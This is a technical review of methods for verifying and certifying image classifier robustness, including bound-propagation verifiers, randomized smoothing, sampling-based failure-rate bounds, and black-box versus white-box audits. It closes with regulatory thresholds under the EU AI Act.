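Baluta and colleagues compared PROVERO with ERAN, which also propagates bounds, on their 33 MNIST networks, allowing changes of 0.01 to 0.25 per pixel. For changes above 0.05, ERAN was inconclusive on more than half of the inputs. PROVERO, with a limit of 10 minutes per image, returned "yes" or "no" in over 95% of the cases that ERAN left undecided. On the five ImageNet networks, ERAN timed out.

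But a "yes" from ERAN proves that there are no adversarial examples, whereas a "yes" from PROVERO only limits the failure rate, here to 0.11%. A "no" from PROVERO is more informative, because it requires at least one failure, which proves that an adversarial example exists. The published figures don't separate PROVERO's "yes" and "no" answers. Baluta and colleagues also report that PROVERO returned "yes" whenever ERAN did, but this is a weak check, since a classifier with no adversarial examples can never fail a random test.

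The comparison is somewhat unfair to ERAN because Baluta and colleagues used only one of its four analyses. Another ran out of memory, and they left out the two slower, more precise ones.

Verifiers have improved since then. Marzari and colleagues describe the leading recent tools as combining CROWN-style bounds with splitting and running on GPUs. But in December 2025 they wrote that formal methods still scale poorly with network size, and that the best tools fail to settle some entries in the field's annual competition. Larger perturbations also make verification harder, because they let more units switch on or off.

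### Sampling inside the verifier

Marzari and colleagues propose PT-LiRPA, which uses sampling to tighten the bounds. CROWN's straight lines depend on the range of each hidden unit, and interval propagation makes these ranges too wide. With exact ranges, CROWN would certify a change of at least 0.333 for the small network, nearly the full distance of 0.341. PT-LiRPA runs random inputs through the network, records the lowest and highest values entering each unit, and uses these ranges in CROWN instead of those from interval propagation.

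Sampled ranges are usually too narrow, so the result is no longer a proof. The weaker of the two guarantees Marzari and colleagues offer is that, with a chosen confidence, the bounds hold for at least a chosen share of the perturbation set, say 99.9%. If the lower bound is positive, the random failure rate under uniform noise is then at most 0.1%. A black-box tester can establish the same limit at 99% confidence with about 4,600 queries and no failures.

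The stronger guarantee covers the whole set. It uses extreme value theory to extend each sampled range beyond its most extreme value, by an amount based on the gap between the two most extreme values. For the small network, this gives an output range of −34.9 to 24.3. The lower end is much closer to the true value of −33 than CROWN's −42 is.

The stated 99% confidence in these ranges is doubtful. The published formula requires extensions several hundred times as large as the gap for 99% confidence in all five units of the small network, but the extension at the lower end of the first unit's range is 0.06, only about twice the gap expected among 10,000 samples. The problem is worse in high dimensions. If a first-layer unit gives equal weight to 3,072 inputs, 10,000 random samples typically cover only about 4% of its true range, so the extension has to supply nearly all the rest.

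On MNIST and CIFAR networks, PT-LiRPA certified perturbations up to 3.62 times as large as those worst-case verifiers could prove safe. Some of this gain probably comes from avoiding overly conservative bounds. But wrongly certifying unsafe perturbations would also produce a gain, so comparing certified sizes can't distinguish the two causes.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation* (Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot, 2026) uses sampling when the noise distribution is only partly known. It represents the distribution with a probability box, which sets upper and lower limits on the probability that an input is below each possible value. The true distribution may lie anywhere between these limits. An earlier method runs whole sets of inputs through the network and gets guaranteed limits on the failure rate, but these can be very wide. Chwiałkowski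 and colleagues run samples through the network instead, and prove error bounds that hold if the samples cover the box densely enough.

They tested the method on the ACAS Xu networks, both on its own and as a check on how overcautious the earlier method is. These networks have only five inputs, so a grid with 20 values per input has 3.2 million points. For a CIFAR-10 image, a grid with two values per input would have 2^3,072 points.

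### A limit on random failures without sampling

The weights can also limit the random failure rate without any sampling. Kůrková (2026), in *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data*, considers two-class networks whose hidden units replace negative numbers by zero, and perturbations of fixed L2 length ε in a random direction. For a network with u units, she proves that

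p ≤ u · exp( −a²d / 2ε² ),

where a is the distance from the input to the nearest point at which any unit switches on or off.

Between such switches the network is linear, so the input lies in a region with flat sides, at most one per unit. The label can change only if the perturbation crosses one of these sides. In high dimensions, few random directions lead far towards any particular side, and the share that crosses a side at distance a is at most exp(−a²d / 2ε²). Summing this over all the units gives the bound.

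For a CIFAR-10 classifier with 10,000 units, the bound is below one in a billion if a is at least 14% of ε. Showing the same by counting failures would take billions of queries. But if a is less than about 7.7% of ε, the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative.

Kůrková concludes that robustness grows rapidly with the input dimension and declines only mildly with the number of units. The formula supports this if *a* stays the same, but a larger network has more switching points, so the nearest one is likely to be closer. Most switches also don't change the label. In the small network, the nearest switching point is at an L2 distance of 0.27 and the nearest adversarial example is at 0.46. With millions of units, *a* could easily be too small for the bound to be useful, even if the classifier hardly ever fails.

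The result concerns only random perturbations. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*, find that robustness to the smallest successful perturbation can get worse as the input dimension grows. The two findings are compatible because random changes, unlike deliberate ones, tend to cancel out in high dimensions.

### Do auditors need the weights?

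Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that rigorous audits need more than queries, which most outside audits of leading AI systems had relied on. One of their objections is that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. This is correct for worst-case robustness, but an upper bound on the failure rate under random sampling requires only that the samples are independent and the classifier doesn't change.

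Their other objections are more practical. With gradients, auditors can find failures that undirected searches miss, and many black-box attacks are slower approximations of white-box ones. Auditors who see only outputs can't examine a safety filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test inputs can also correct the answers to those inputs without fixing the underlying flaw. Fresh random noise makes this harder, though a developer who knows the noise distribution can still train for it. Casper and colleagues want auditors to see training data, documentation and internal test results as well.

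*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum that an informative audit needs, because queries are easy to repeat, work for any kind of model and carry less risk than stronger forms of access. The results cover only the inputs tried, and only if the developer gives auditors the same system as everyone else, so the paper goes too far in describing them as guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since this one also considers when auditors need more than black-box access.

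An auditor who wants to know how often a camera's classifier fails under ordinary noise gains little from the weights. If someone might attack the classifier, the weights are valuable, mainly because they let the auditor test it with stronger attacks. The weights also make it possible in principle to prove that no adversarial example exists within a given range of perturbations, but verifiers still work poorly on large networks, so an auditor with full access may still be unable to rule one out.

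Developers worry that outsiders could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on the developer's premises, or run white-box tests remotely without being able to copy the weights. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one.

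## Can sampling give a worst-case guarantee if noise is added to the classifier's input?

Sampling can give a worst-case guarantee, but only for a new classifier built from the old one. The new classifier submits many noisy copies of an image to the original and returns the class that the original predicts most often. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves a lower bound on how far an attacker would have to move an image to change this vote. The bound holds for any original classifier, and a tester can calculate it from the predicted labels alone.

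If f is the original classifier, the smoothed classifier g is defined as

g(x) = the class c with the highest Pr[ f(x + noise) = c ],

where the noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ, and independent for each of the d input numbers. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a large network, so in practice the vote is an estimate.

### Why the vote changes slowly

Suppose the original classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies of the airplane photograph "airplane". An attacker who shifts the photograph slightly also shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The new cloud overlaps almost completely with the old one, so the original classifier must still label most of the new copies "airplane", however erratic it is.

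To put a number on this, Cohen and colleagues look for the classifier that would lose the most votes. Let p_A be the share of "airplane" votes before the attack, and let δ be the attacker's shift, with length r. The worst classifier has to place its "bird" region where the shifted cloud is densest compared with the original one. At the point x + z, the ratio of the two densities is

exp( (δ · z)/σ² − r²/2σ² ).

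This ratio depends only on how far z extends in the direction of the attack. The worst "bird" region is therefore everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction.

Along any single direction, the noise follows an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ. A boundary that leaves a share p_A of the copies on the "airplane" side is at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the photograph, where Φ⁻¹(p_A) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable stays below with probability p_A. After the shift, the share of "airplane" votes is

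Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ ).

This is above one half as long as r is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

No other classifier with the same p_A loses more votes than this, so no perturbation shorter than R can change the smoothed classifier's label. With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 99%, R is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58.

The same formula earlier gave an estimate of the distance to the original classifier's nearest adversarial example. A thin spike of failures could make that estimate far too large, but so few noisy samples land in the spike that it hardly affects the smoothed classifier. For the smoothed classifier, the flat boundary is the worst case, so the formula gives a lower bound on the distance to its nearest adversarial example.

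The result also has the form of the Lipschitz certificates in the previous section. Cohen and colleagues note that later work showed that Φ⁻¹ of a class's share of the vote has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. The label cannot change until the leading class's share falls to one half, where Φ⁻¹ is zero, so dividing Φ⁻¹(p_A) by 1/σ gives R. The tester knows this constant, having chosen the noise.

No one can prove a larger radius from p_A alone, since the classifier with the flat boundary really does change its label just beyond R. More information can help if there are more than two classes. If the runner-up in the vote has a share of at most p_B, the radius is

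R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

If "airplane" gets 45% of the votes and every other class gets at most 10%, the guaranteed radius is 0.58σ, even though "airplane" has no majority. The usual procedure assumes that all the other votes go to a single class, so it gives no guarantee in this case.

### From votes to a certificate

To certify an image, the tester proceeds as follows:

1. Submit 100 noisy copies and pick the most frequent class.
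2. Submit 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute the lower Clopper–Pearson bound on its probability, with α = 0.001, and use this as p_A.
4. If p_A is at most one half, abstain. Otherwise, report the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The tester needs two samples because a class picked for being common in one sample tends to be more common in that sample than it is overall.

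If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies are classified as "airplane", p_A is 98.9%, and with σ = 0.25 the certified radius is 0.57. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values, alters each by about 2.6 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. The certificate is false with probability at most 0.1%, so certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would produce at most ten false certificates on average.

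Someone who only wants a label, not a certificate, can use far fewer noisy copies. On ImageNet photographs with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues got a prediction from 100 copies in 0.15 seconds. Their method abstained when the vote was too close to call, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by moving an image near the edge of its certified radius, where "airplane" may have only slightly more than half of the votes. A small vote will then often end in an abstention even though the certificate is correct.

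### What more queries buy

The radius has an upper limit that depends on the number of queries, even if every copy gets the same label. With n unanimous votes, p_A is α^(1/n), which for α = 0.001 gives:

| Unanimous votes | p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.35σ |

A radius of 5σ would take 24 million votes, and 6σ would take 7 billion. The radius grows so slowly because, in the worst case, all the undetected failures lie behind one flat boundary, and the tail of a bell curve thins very quickly. To rule out a boundary at 6σ, the tester has to show that the failure rate is below one in a billion.

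Extra queries help even less if some of the copies fail. If the true share of "airplane" votes is 99%, the radius can't exceed 2.33σ, however many queries are used. A typical sample of 1,000 gives about 2.0σ, and 100,000 gives 2.29σ.

To certify larger distances, the tester therefore has to add more noise, but this makes the images harder to classify.

### The guarantee covers a different classifier

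The certificate does not apply to the classifier the tester was given. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) say this explicitly about their own version of the method in *Denoised Smoothing*. The original classifier could label the airplane photograph "truck" after one colour value changed by a single step, and the vote would hardly change.

Smoothing avoids the impossibility argument about two classifiers that differ only at one image that was never submitted. Queries still can't tell the two apart, but a single image has probability zero under Gaussian noise, so both classifiers have the same smoothed version.

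A company that certifies the smoothed classifier but keeps selling the original one has therefore proved nothing about deliberate attacks on its product. The votes show only that the original's random failure rate under this noise is probably at most 1 − p_A. To benefit from the certificate, the company has to classify every customer's image by a vote over noisy copies. A customer can also do this without the company's help, by adding the noise to each copy before submitting it. If the service accepts only whole brightness levels, the customer can round the noisy copies, because the proof still holds when rounding is treated as part of f.

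A classifier's prediction can be robust but wrong, so researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size.

### Accuracy under noise, and how denoisers help

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 97, which is 194 times the length of a perturbation of 0.5. If a classifier was trained on clean photographs, its training set contained nothing like these noisy copies. Salman and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50, once smoothed, had an accuracy of 12% on ImageNet and a certified accuracy of 4% at a radius of 0.5.

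Cohen and colleagues avoided this by training their networks on noisy images. Even so, accuracy without any attack fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. This solution is also unavailable to someone who has only a pre-trained classifier.

Salman and colleagues instead put a denoiser, a second network that removes noise, in front of the unchanged classifier. They treat the two networks together as f, so the proof applies without modification. They first train the denoiser to reproduce the clean image, then fine-tune it so that a classifier gives the denoised image the same label as the clean one. Fine-tuning needs gradients through the classifier, so when they can only query the classifier, they use other networks as stand-ins. The resulting denoiser also works for the unseen classifier. They applied the method to four commercial image services, from Microsoft, Google,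 Amazon and Clarifai.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, didn't train anything. They took a publicly available diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise of many different strengths, and paired it with a publicly available classifier. For each σ, they pick the step of the diffusion process that has the same ratio of noise to image, and run the model once at that step. These are the certified accuracies on ImageNet:

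| What gets smoothed | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| The same with a denoiser, black-box access | 31% | 12% | 4% |
| ResNet-50 trained on noise | 49% | 37% | 29% |
| Diffusion model and large classifier | 71% | 54% | 38% |

Part of the last row's lead comes from a much better classifier, which gets 88.6% of clean photographs right. Results on CIFAR-10 suggest that the diffusion model matters too. With a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 55.7% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 41% for the purpose-built denoisers of Salman and colleagues.

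Noise still lowers accuracy. The large ImageNet classifier drops from 88.6% to 82.8% at σ = 0.25 and to 60.0% at σ = 1. At a radius of 3, its certified accuracy is 13.1%, below the 23.4% of the best specially trained network. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model invents content when an image is very noisy, which can lead the classifier to the wrong class. Another reason for the gap may be that they used only 10,000 votes per ImageNet photograph, where Cohen and colleagues used 100,000. With σ = 1 and α = 0.001, an image reaches a radius of 3 only if at most 3 of the 10,000 copies fail, whereas about 100 of 100,000 could fail.

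Running the diffusion model through all its steps produced sharper pictures but made classification worse, because each step adds fresh noise and the model fills in details that were not in the photograph. A newer sampler that adds no noise between steps did better than a single pass. With σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, it raised one classifier's accuracy from 35.8% to 53.8%, though it needs 35 runs of the diffusion model for every noisy copy. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds a second, local round of smoothing after the denoising and reports raising the best certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5 from 36% to 53%.

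### Small changes to every pixel

Smoothing works much less well for L∞ distance. Changing each of d numbers by up to r can produce a change with an L2 length of √d · r, so an L2 radius of R certifies an L∞ radius of only R/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, so the radius of 0.57 covered only 2.6 steps per colour value. For an ImageNet photograph, √d is about 388, and a radius of 0.5 covers only a third of a step.

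A different kind of noise can't solve this problem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the noise is independent for each input number, the certifiable L∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d for a given σ and given shares of the vote. The paper's worst case is a classifier that adds up all the input numbers. As with the equal-weight linear classifier from earlier, independent noise mostly cancels out in the sum, but an attacker's changes don't.

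Uniform noise is even worse for certifying an L∞ radius. If each of the d input values changes by up to b, the certifiable radius is below 2b/d, however one-sided the vote is. For a CIFAR-10 image and noise as large as the whole brightness range (b = 1), this limit is about a sixth of one brightness step (1/255). Many testers use uniform noise to measure failure rates within an L∞ distance, but it is nearly useless for certifying that distance.

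*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming independent noise. For a fixed L∞ radius, the noise variance at nearly every pixel must grow in proportion to d, until the noise obscures the image. These results apply to guarantees that must hold for every possible f. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) suggests getting around this limit by collecting more information about the original classifier than its share of correct votes.

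Better noise can still improve the constants. In *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) treat certification as an optimisation over all functions that have values between 0 and 1 and the observed average over the noise around x. They look for the function whose average falls the most when x moves. If the lowest possible average is still above one half, the label is safe. This method gives the same radius as before with Gaussian noise, but also works with other kinds. It splits the bound into two terms, one that improves with accuracy under the noise and one that improves with the overlap between the original and shifted noise distributions.

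They argue that Gaussian noise is a poor compromise between the two because, in high dimensions, nearly all of it lands at about the same distance from the image. They use noise that is more concentrated towards the centre. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy from 43% to 46% at an L2 radius of 0.5. A variant for L∞ distance raised it from 25% to 32% at a radius of 8/255. On ImageNet, they got no useful L∞ certificates.

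### Certificates that hold on average

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) calculates that certifying all 50,000 validation photographs on the same graphics card would take more than 1,500 hours. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recommends networks with a small Lipschitz constant built into every layer. These networks need only one pass per certificate, but they have to be trained from scratch.

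Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote's outcome from the clean image. They compare its predictions with real votes on a set of calibration images and subtract a safety allowance from all later predictions. One pass through this network then replaces up to 10,000 queries, and certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of the original method's. But they build the second network from the original's weights, so black-box access is not enough. Their guarantee also assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, which is not true of images altered by an attacker.

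Proxy Certificates, which Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) introduced in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, allow for altered images. The tester first runs the full certificate, which takes 2,000 queries per image, on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. The tester then submits one noisy copy of each image and records the score of the predicted class. Using these scores, the tester sets the threshold as low as possible while ensuring that few of the images without a certificate score above it. In service, the proxy approves an image if a single noisy copy scores above the threshold. The method requires access to the classifier's scores.

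For an attacker who can move each image by up to r, the guarantee is

Pr[ the attack changes the label and the proxy approves the image ] ≤ α,

with α = 5%. The probability is an average over future images, the noise and the choice of calibration images. To allow for the attack, the tester calibrates to a stricter level, Φ( Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ ). With σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% for r = 0.14 and 0.4% for r = 0.5.

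For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the two methods certify these shares of images:

| L2 radius | Full certificate | Proxy alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 29.0% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | no result |

The gap at radius 0.75 is probably due to calibrating on too few images. The stricter level there is 0.08%, but the calibration formula always counts one extra false approval as a precaution, so the lowest rate it can establish with 500 images is 0.2%. Reaching 0.08% would take at least about 1,200 images. A calibration that used more compute, with 20,000 noisy copies per image, did produce results at this radius for a larger model. It certified 38.9% of images, compared with 59.8% for the full certificate.

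Zargarbashi and colleagues report that certification takes 1,950 times fewer queries, but the smoothed classifier still needs 50 queries to choose the label by vote. With those included, the total falls from 2,000 queries to 51, a factor of 39. The tester can also use the proxy as a first check and run the full certificate on the images the proxy rejects. At a radius of 0.14, this approves 72.4% of images and takes an average of 829 queries per image. That is 2.3 percentage points more images than the full certificate approves alone. Only the proxy approved these extra images, so they have no individual guarantee.

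The guarantee limits wrong approvals to 5% of all images, not 5% of approvals. At a radius of 0.5, where the proxy approves 29% of images, up to 17% of its approvals could therefore be wrong without violating the guarantee. The measured rate was 0.26% of all images, or about 1% of approvals. However, the errors may be concentrated in a few classes, and Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that the rate can exceed 5% in rare ones. They also assume that the attacker doesn't control which images arrive. An attacker who can choose the image as well as the perturbation could keep submitting the kind of image that the proxy wrongly approves.

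## Can measurements at sampled inputs certify the whole classifier?

Measurements at sampled inputs can show how often a classifier fails, or what share of inputs are fragile, provided the tester draws the inputs at random from those the classifier will receive in use. They can't certify its behavior on every input. A classifier that fails on one photograph in a million will usually make no errors in a test with a thousand photographs.

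### A second sample, this time of inputs

Let p(x) be the random failure rate at input x. The failure rate of the whole classifier is the average

P = E[ p(X) ], with X drawn from the input distribution,

where the input distribution describes which images arrive in service. The tester has to choose it separately from the perturbation distribution, and it is usually the harder choice. A computer can generate any amount of noise, but someone has to photograph airplanes in fog, at dusk and from odd angles, about as often as these conditions will occur.

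Suppose the tester draws N photographs and submits n noisy copies of each. The squared standard error of the estimated P is

Var[ p(X) ] / N + E[ p(X)(1 − p(X)) ] / (N · n).

Extra copies shrink only the term on the right. If 1% of photographs fail on every noisy copy and the others never fail, that term is already zero. A test with 100 photographs and 10,000 copies of each uses a million queries and still has a standard error of one percentage point. It also has a 37% chance of including no fragile photographs. A test with 10,000 photographs and one copy of each uses a hundredth of the queries and has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points.

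With one copy per photograph, the results are independent trials with probability P, so the usual binomial bounds apply directly to P. But the tester learns almost nothing about any particular photograph.

### What gRoMA's error bound covers

Levy and colleagues' tool, gRoMA, measures a small number of inputs closely. It draws images from one class and skips those the network misclassifies. On each remaining image it runs RoMA, which fits a bell curve to the image's runner-up scores, and it then averages the results. On a CIFAR-10 network with 93.7% accuracy, average robustness scores from 100 images per class ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes.

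It isn't entirely clear what these percentages measure. The published definition counts a failure when the score of the image's own class changes by 0.07 or more, so an airplane score that drops from 0.91 to 0.83 is a failure even though the label stays the same. But the algorithm calls RoMA, which checks whether the runner-up score exceeds a threshold.

To bound the error, Levy and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality in its general form. If all N scores lie between a and b, the average is off by t or more with probability at most

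2 · exp( −2Nt² / (b − a)² ).

They set t to 5 percentage points and assume that the scores span ten standard deviations, five on each side of the average. For ships, they report a probability of less than 0.16% that the error exceeds 5 points. These figures imply a standard deviation of about 2.7 points and an assumed range of about 27.

Nothing guarantees that range, because a robustness score can lie anywhere between 0 and 100%. With the full range, the formula gives a "probability" above 1 for 100 images, so it provides no guarantee. A valid bound of 5 points at 99% confidence requires 1,060 images. Levy and colleagues justify the narrower range by assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution, but a normal curve with the ship class's average and standard deviation would put about 43% of ships above 100%. The assumption is also least reliable when a sample happens to miss the fragile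 images, because the sample's standard deviation is then small and the resulting range too narrow.

Even a valid 5-point margin would be too wide to show that airplanes are more robust than ships, because the measured failure rates are all below half a point. The comparison is also uneven because the airplane images concentrated on a single aircraft model, the Airbus A320-200, which is why Levy and colleagues expected a high score.

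The bound also leaves out the error of the local estimates. It covers only the difference between the average RoMA score in the sample and the average over the whole class. If RoMA misses rare failures, both averages are too high, and sampling more images doesn't correct this. Levy and Perl therefore overstate the result when they write that gRoMA guarantees a small deviation from the true population value.

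Simply counting failures would avoid this problem. The share of failures among an image's noisy copies is correct on average, however many copies the tester uses. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to these shares with the full range from 0 to 1, then accounts for the randomness in both the choice of images and the noise.

### What an average hides

As with RoMA's average for cats, a few fragile images could account for most of the failures behind gRoMA's average for ships. If the classifier failed on 27% of perturbations for one ship image in a hundred and on about 0.2% for the rest, the results would match both the reported average and the standard deviation implied by the error bound. An operator would want to know about such images, especially if they share a feature such as rain on the lens.

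Li and colleagues report a whole curve instead of an average. Their cumulative robustness function is

R(t) = the share of inputs x with p(x) ≤ t.

For their network, which reads handwritten characters, R is about 95% at t = 10^−5, 86% at 10^−10 and 74% at 10^−15. So about one character in twenty has a failure rate above 10^−5, and these characters account for nearly all of the average failure rate. Li and colleagues could draw as many inputs as they liked, because a program generated new characters at random. The result applies to real handwriting only to the extent that the program imitates it well.

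For N sampled inputs, a sharpened form of a theorem that Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1956 bounds the input-sampling error of such a curve by √( ln(2/α) / 2N ) at every t at once, with confidence 1 − α. With 800 characters and 95% confidence, the bound is 4.8 percentage points. This assumes that each local failure rate is exact, but the rates estimated by splitting with only ten moves per level may be far from exact.

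A tester who needs only one point on the curve can account for both kinds of error by counting. Suppose a regulator requires that at least 99% of inputs have a failure rate of at most 0.1%. The tester submits 4,603 noisy copies of each photograph and passes it only if none fails, so a photograph that violates the limit passes less than 1% of the time. The classifier passes if all 463 sampled photographs pass, which would have a probability below 1% if more than 1% of photographs violated the limit. With perfect local measurements, 459 photographs would be enough, so allowing for local errors adds only four. The whole test takes about 2.1 million queries, or under two hours at 0.003 seconds each. The test is so strict that a classifier with a failure rate of one in ten million on every photograph would still fail about one time in five.

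### A guarantee for most confident predictions

*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) measures distances instead of failure rates. It uses a local robustness oracle, which is any procedure that takes an input and returns the distance to the nearest adversarial example. For each sampled input x, the method records this distance, ρ(x), and the classifier's confidence in its prediction.

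The confidence matters because no useful classifier is robust everywhere. Any classifier that assigns more than one label has boundaries between classes, and inputs right next to a boundary have a tiny ρ(x). Blohm and colleagues therefore ask how robust the classifier is on inputs where its confidence is at least κ.

For any distance r and confidence level κ, a counterexample is an input with confidence of at least κ and ρ(x) below r. On a plot of confidence against distance, these counterexamples fill a corner-shaped region. The method needs a sample that contains at least one point from every such region whose probability is at least θ. Such a sample is an ε-net, where ε is the probability θ, not a perturbation size. If a region contains no points from the ε-net, its probability is below θ.

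Corner-shaped regions on a plane have a VC dimension of 2, and a standard theorem then gives a sufficient sample size. It is the smallest s that satisfies

s ≥ 2/(θ ln 2) · ( ln(2/α) + 2 ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sθ/8)) ).

The formula doesn't include the input dimension, the number of classes or the size of the network. As with coin tosses, this is because the method keeps very little information about each input, here two numbers. With θ = 0.01% and α = 1%, the formula requires 989,534 inputs. A tester who fixed a single r and κ in advance would need only about 53,000 to show that the corresponding region has a probability below θ. The other 937,000 or so are needed to make the result hold for all combinations of r and κ at once, which lets the tester choose them after seeing the data.

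Suppose the sample contains no counterexample for some r and κ. With probability at least 1 − α over the choice of sample, the guarantee is then

Pr[ ρ(X) < r, given that the confidence at X is at least κ ] < θ/c,

where c is a minimum share of inputs that must reach confidence κ. Without this minimum, the tester could pick a κ that almost no input reaches, and the result would be meaningless. With c = 1%, the bound is 0.01%/1%, or 1%. It is tighter at more common confidence levels. If half of all inputs reach κ, fewer than 0.02% of those can have a distance below r.

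An operator can use the sample as a lookup table. For a new photograph with confidence κ, the table gives the smallest distance found among sampled inputs with confidence of at least κ. The probability that a new photograph's actual distance is smaller than the listed one is less than θ times the number of steps in the table. In the experiments with θ = 0.01%, the tables had between 3 and 60 steps, so this probability was at most 0.6%.

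### How it held up on new images

Blohm and colleagues ran the procedure 230 times on 40 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with up to 9.5 million parameters. The longest runs averaged about five hours. In 211 of the 230 runs, the 10,000 test images were consistent with the guarantees.

With α = 1%, only two or three violations would be expected, so 19 are too many to dismiss. Some may be noise in the check itself, since only about 130 test images count at the highest confidence levels, and two exceptions among them are enough to exceed the 1% limit. Blohm and colleagues note that most of the violations came from two of the ten settings they tried, and that in one of these, five of the six violations involved the same batch of images. Without those two settings, they count 5 violations in 180 runs and call this close to 1%. The rate is nearly 3%, and choosing which settings to leave out after seeing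 the results biases it downward.

The way they drew the inputs is a more likely cause. They had far fewer than a million new photographs, so they picked images at random from a validation set and added Gaussian noise. For CIFAR-10, this set has 10,000 photographs, so each appeared about 99 times with different noise. The result is a random sample of noisy copies of these 10,000 photographs, but not of photographs in general.

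A second theorem by Blohm and colleagues covers mismatches of this kind. Let Λ be the total variation distance between the sampled distribution and the real one, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. The bound then rises from θ/c to

(θ + Λ) / (c − Λ).

With the settings above, a Λ of 0.001 raises the bound from 1% to 12%, and a Λ of 0.005 raises it above 100%. A new photograph is almost never a slightly noisy copy of an old one, so the real Λ is probably close to 1. The proof also works if Λ is the distance between the distributions of just the two recorded numbers, confidence and ρ(x). That distance may be far smaller, but nobody knows how small, so for real photographs the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

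### What the guarantee inherits from the oracle

The statement above is about ρ(x), the distance the oracle reports, so what it guarantees depends on how the oracle finds that distance. Blohm and colleagues used two kinds of oracle. One runs PGD, the gradient attack, with up to 500 small steps, and reports the distance to the closest adversarial example it finds. A closer one may exist, so the guarantee is only that this attack will rarely succeed within distance r. The other oracle uses auto_LiRPA, a tool that propagates bounds through the network, and reports a distance within which it has proved there are no adversarial examples. The guarantee then limits the share of confidently classified inputs that have any adversarial example within r. Proofs take longer, so Blohm and colleagues settled for 31,635 inputs and a bound of 5%. They applied this oracle only to the MNIST networks, the largest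 of which has 663,000 parameters.

Both oracles need the classifier's weights. A black-box tester could use ProCerDCL's radius search instead. At 0.003 seconds per query and the average number of draws per input in its published tests, the search would take three to five months for 31,635 inputs and eight to twelve years for a million. The result would again bound only random failures.

Even if the oracle proves its answers, the bound allows a few percent of confident inputs to be fragile, and an attacker who can choose the photograph will look for one.

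### A failure rate fixed by a regulator

Levy and Perl want to turn such measurements into a legal test. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability θ and a perturbation domain, the kinds and sizes of disturbance the system must withstand. They compare this to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate. Then gRoMA estimates the failure rate and an upper bound on it, and the system passes if the bound is no higher than θ. Anyone with query access could repeat the test.

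Separating the two stages is sensible because engineers can measure a failure rate but have no special authority to decide how many missed pedestrians are acceptable. Fixing θ in advance also stops a developer from choosing the limit after seeing the result.

Levy and Perl's proposal undermines this discipline where it allows the tester to narrow the perturbation domain until the scores pass RoMA's normality test. The certificate then covers only the disturbances in the narrowed domain, which may not be the ones the authority had in mind. The proposal does require the report to flag any uncertified parts of the original domain.

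Levy and Perl map the scheme onto the EU's AI Act. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk, and Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They associate Article 33 with independent assessment bodies, which could run the test. They argue that the Act never sets a numerical level of acceptable risk. This is true, but the Act is closer to their scheme than they suggest. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose, and requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable". The Act does not give the number or name an authority to set it.

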